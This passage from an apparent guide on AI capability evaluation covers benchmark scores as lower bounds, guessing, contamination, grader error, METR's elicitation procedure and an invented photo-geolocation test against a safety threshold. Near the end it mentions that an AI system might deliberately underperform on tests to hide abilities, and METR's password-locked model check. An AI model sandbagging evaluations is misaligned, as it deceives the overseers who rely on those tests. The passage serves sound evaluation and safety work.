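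- The number of prompts tried on each model, and the questions used to choose among them
- The accuracy of every model under every prompt, not just the highest
- The number of test questions and of separate images, with a standard error for each score
- The answers gained and lost between prompts, with the paired standard error
- The extraction rule and the parse rate for each model and prompt
- The calls, tokens, time and money used per question, with the cost of the prompt search listed separately
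- The saved outputs and question-level scores, so that others can repeat the calculations

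## What a benchmark score says about capability

A benchmark score is usually better read as a lower bound on what a model can do than as a direct measurement of it. A model that answers 64 percent of a set of questions correctly can answer about that many under those conditions, but a score of only 35 percent may be low because of the prompt, as with Qwen3-VL-2B on WeMath. However, guessing, leaked test questions and grading errors can raise a score above what the model can do.

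### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can establish lower bounds on an AI system's capabilities. A system that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much. If it fails, it might still succeed with a different prompt, a new tool or further training, and there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has already found the best method.

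A model's expected accuracy with any one allowed method is a lower bound on the highest expected accuracy it can reach with any of them. A measured score also depends on chance, so the lower end of its confidence interval is a safer lower bound than the score itself. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent. The cautious claim in that case is that the model can reach an expected accuracy of at least 74 percent.

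Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that benchmark accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that misunderstood the request or one whose safety training suppresses the ability. For example, a model that refuses to read a licence plate gets the same score, zero, as one that can't make out the letters.

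The bound also applies only to questions like those in the test. Anwar and colleagues suggest stating a capability together with the inputs on which it holds. For example, a model may read pressure gauges reliably in clear, front-on photographs but not in dim or tilted ones. A score of 60 percent on a mix of both supports only the claim that the ability is partly present.

### What can push a score too high

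Guessing inflates scores most under pass@k, a measure that counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct. For pure guessing among four options,

```
pass@k = 1 − (3/4)^k

k = 1:    25.0 percent
k = 5:    76.3 percent
k = 10:   94.4 percent
```

A pass@10 score of 94 percent on such questions is therefore not evidence of ability. Self-consistency avoids this problem because it returns a single answer. Pass@k makes more sense when a user could recognize the correct attempt, for instance by running each generated program to see whether it works.

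METR (2024), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists some signs of lucky guesses in its *Guidelines for capability elicitation*. They include success on very hard tasks and scores that vary widely between runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them, so the model may recall the answers. Anwar and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 did better on the more popular online programming and mathematics problems, but only among those published before its training data ended. Removing leaked questions is hard because copies spread. In another study they cite, blocking the source websites of MMLU, a text benchmark, reduced its contamination by only 1.5 percent.

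Visual benchmarks can also leak into training data, and a model might then recall an answer from the wording of the question without using the image. ISED recommends keeping a large share of the questions private and comparing scores on the public and private questions. If a model scores 70 percent on the public questions and 55 percent on equally difficult private ones, 55 percent is the better estimate of its capability. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that the US standards agency NIST has started a programme that tests vision-language models on images the developers haven't seen.

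An unusually high score isn't enough to prove contamination. METR asks for specific evidence before an evaluator discards a result, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, or a high score despite poor reasoning. Poor reasoning is weaker evidence on visual questions, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached the answer.

Grading errors can move a score in either direction. If a is the true accuracy, r the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

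```
measured accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

a = 0.40, r = 0.05, w = 0.15:
0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.47
```

Here the grader adds 7 points to the score, even though it judges most answers correctly. Weaker models produce more wrong answers that a lenient grader can accept.

METR is cautious about correcting errors that favour the model, because an evaluator who wanted a low score could dismiss successes as flukes. It therefore recommends changing and rerunning a task only if the task has a clear bug, or if a new test with people shows that it has become easier.

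### Why safety evaluators look for the best result

In a safety evaluation, underestimating a model's abilities is usually a more serious error than overestimating them. An overestimate may lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release, but an underestimate may lead it to release a dangerous model without adequate protection. The elicitation gap, defined in the background section, shows how much a test with the baseline prompt would have underestimated the model.

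Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that developers should have to state and justify their assumption that evaluators have adequately elicited a model's abilities. METR gives three reasons not to test a model only as it is:

- Somebody may modify the model later, for example after its developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them.
- Once many people use a model, some of them will try approaches that the evaluators didn't.
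- A developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

The gap can be large, as an example from coding shows. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With a simple set-up that let it run commands and edit files, the model solved about 33 percent of them. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2 percent.

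That gap of 29 points involves much more than prompting. Pimpale and colleagues note that the strongest systems usually give a model more tools or computation, and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests. The result is also old, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models trained for such work might depend less on elaborate set-ups, though they called this very uncertain. METR was still researching the effect of different set-ups two years later, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

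### METR's procedure

METR wrote its guidelines for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, but most of the procedure also works for visual questions. The procedure requires separate development and test sets.

1. **Do basic elicitation.** Train the model to follow instructions and use tools, give it suitable tools and let it write out its reasoning. If there are several versions, use the one that performs best.
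2. **Sort the remaining failures.** Read the failed outputs on the development set and judge whether each cause looks easy to fix.
3. **Make a further effort.** Fix the easy failures and try to reduce the others. Stop after dealing with all the major causes, or after dealing with the five largest if new ones keep appearing.
4. **Run the test set.** Correct any easily fixed failures that remain, but leave the rest.
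5. **Report the result with a safety margin.** Explain the failures, and state that no known, easy change would greatly improve the score.

METR sorts failures into three categories. The visual examples in this table are invented:

| Category | Meaning | Visual example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small, general fix would remove it | The model refuses, or the output limit cuts off its answer | Fix and rerun, or count as a success |
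| Real | Nobody knows an obvious fix | The model confuses two similar symbols, whatever the prompt | Leave as a failure |
| Tradeoff | A fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others | Enlarging one detail makes the model miss the wider scene | Fix as if spurious, or leave after a reasonable effort on the development set |

The categories depend on judgement. METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the categories work as expected. A failure that looks real may also disappear once somebody finds a better prompt.

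The margin covers improvements that other people may find later. METR (2024) tried to estimate its size with 195 agent tasks. The original GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5 percent. OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded on 30 percent with the same simple set-up. METR's work on prompts, tools and choosing among possible actions raised this to 38 percent, but that gain wasn't statistically significant.

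This suggests that competent training matters more than later adjustments, but it's only weak evidence about margins for current vision-language models. METR tested one old model family on agent tasks, couldn't train the models with full access to their weights, and expected that performance could still improve substantially. Prompting alone has since raised newer models' scores on visual mathematics by more than 8 points.

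### The procedure on an invented visual test

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can name the city district where an ordinary photograph was taken, an ability that could help a stalker. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model might reach 70 percent accuracy. The evaluators have 800 photographs that have never been online, and they use 600 for development and 200 for the final test. Answers are free text, so guessing adds almost nothing to the score.

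On the development set, direct prompting gets 180 photographs right, or 30 percent. For basic elicitation, the evaluators add a CoT prompt and a tool for enlarging parts of the image, which raises the total to 300. They then read the other 300 outputs:

- In 60 cases, the model refused or ran out of tokens. A clearer statement of the purpose and a higher limit turn 42 of these into correct answers.
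- In another 60, it enlarged a street sign and ignored the skyline. Telling it to look at the whole scene first corrects 30 photographs but makes it miss small signs in 12 others, a net gain of 18.
- In the remaining 180, it misjudged the buildings or didn't know the district. Voting over several chains gains 20 answers overall.

The development total is now 300 + 42 + 18 + 20 = 380, or 63.3 percent. The evaluators then freeze the method and run the test set:

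| Stage | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, direct prompting | 600 | 180 | 30.0 |
| Development, basic elicitation | 600 | 300 | 50.0 |
| Development, further effort | 600 | 380 | 63.3 |
| Test, first run | 200 | 116 | 58.0 |
| Test, spurious failures corrected | 200 | 122 | 61.0 |

The last row comes from ten spurious failures. The scoring rule rejected four answers because they used a local spelling, though three were correct. The other six were refusals, and changing the instruction turned three of them into correct answers. The final score is close to the development score, so there is little sign that the evaluators overfitted their method to the development photographs.

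Like the medical retest in the previous section, this last correction could only raise the score. METR's procedure limits this upward bias by correcting only failures whose cause seems unrelated to ability. Some bias remains, which is more acceptable in a safety evaluation than in a ranking of models.

The standard error of the 61 percent score is 3.4 points, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 54 to 68 percent. If the evaluators add 8 points to allow for later improvement, the estimate becomes 69 percent, with an interval from 62 to 76 that includes the 70 percent threshold. In that situation, METR (2024) recommends in its example protocol for agents that evaluators collect more data or treat the model as above the threshold. Distinguishing 69 from 70 percent would take more than 9,000 photographs, so the practical choice is to add the safeguards. With direct prompting and the same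 8-point margin, the estimate would have been 38 percent, and the model would have seemed safely below the threshold.

### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Strong elicitation may give a model an ability that it didn't have before the prompt. Anwar and colleagues use the example of a model that can add but not multiply. If the prompt explains and demonstrates how to multiply by repeated addition, the model may multiply correctly. An evaluator could then credit the model with knowing how to multiply, even though the prompt supplied the method.

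How serious this objection is depends on how much outside information the method adds. This is an approximate order, from least to most:

| Method | What the evaluator adds |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting, "Think step by step", self-consistency | Nothing about how to solve the task, only room to write or more attempts |
| Plan-and-solve and structured CoT prompting | General advice on how to work |
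| A prompt chosen on a development set | Information about which wording suits the benchmark, and any hints in that wording |
| Exemplars with answers only | The answer format, common answers and the relation between images and answers |
| Exemplars with written solutions, including active prompting | A method of solution as well |
| A correct description of each test image | Information about the test question itself, perhaps including the answer |

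A long instruction that explains a complete procedure can teach a model more than one short exemplar, which may do little except show the format. But "Think step by step" is unlikely to teach geometry, so when adding it raises a model's score on WeMath by 20 points, the model almost certainly had most of the necessary skills already.

Anwar and colleagues suggest that information theory might help separate revealed abilities from learned ones. By this measure, choosing the best of 59 fixed prompts passes on at most log2(59), or about 5.9 bits, of information from the development set, while the answers to sixteen four-option exemplars can pass on up to 32 bits. But these figures don't count what people wrote into the prompts or what the exemplar images contain, and a short hint may help the model more than many answers.

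Exemplars can teach a large model more than the answer format, and the model may learn the task itself from them. A gain from exemplars therefore shows what the model can do with that help, but it doesn't show that the model could already do the task.

For misuse, what users can achieve often matters more than whether the exemplars revealed an ability or taught it. If a stalker can paste the same sixteen exemplars into a prompt, the resulting accuracy is a real risk either way. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that evaluators of misuse need to consider only the capabilities that people can elicit, not the model's full potential.

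Users' resources then matter too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses elicitation to judge what malicious users with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power could do, according to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. In the invented test, almost anyone could use the CoT prompt. A gain that required hundreds of labelled photographs would matter less in judging an amateur than in judging a well-funded group.

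This reply doesn't work for risks from a system that acts on its own. Barnett and Thiergart warn that such a system might use abilities that evaluators had failed to elicit, or deliberately do badly on a test. As a partial check, METR proposes trying the whole evaluation on a model trained to hide its abilities unless given a password. If the score is the same with and without the password, the evaluators' procedure can overcome at least that kind of concealment.

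### Official guidance on reporting the effort

Official evaluators have begun to set out how to document elicitation. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency opened a draft of its benchmark practices for comment in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the most detailed advice on elicitation that July, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

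The network says elicitation should bring out a model's abilities to a level that suits the purpose of the test, which may be typical performance in ordinary use rather than the model's maximum. Evaluators should record every change they make to the prompt or settings, including versions they discarded, with the reason for each change and its effect on the results. They should also report the reasoning effort, the service that ran the model, whether safeguards were on, and how they combined repeated attempts.

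The network suggests trying ideas by hand on two to five questions, then splitting the rest, with 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb. On a 200-question benchmark, a 20 percent test set would have only about 40 questions and a standard error of nearly 8 points at 50 percent accuracy, so a small benchmark may need a larger share for testing or less tuning.

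AISI's protocol adds a baseline, a pilot study and the reporting of negative results. Listing the prompts that didn't help is useful to readers because a score of 61 percent after two attempts leaves more room for improvement than the same score after a hundred. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose any relationship with the model's developer, which could affect how hard they searched for better prompts.

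The network doesn't specify how many prompts or hours are enough. METR's test is whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the result, and METR recommends having one try.
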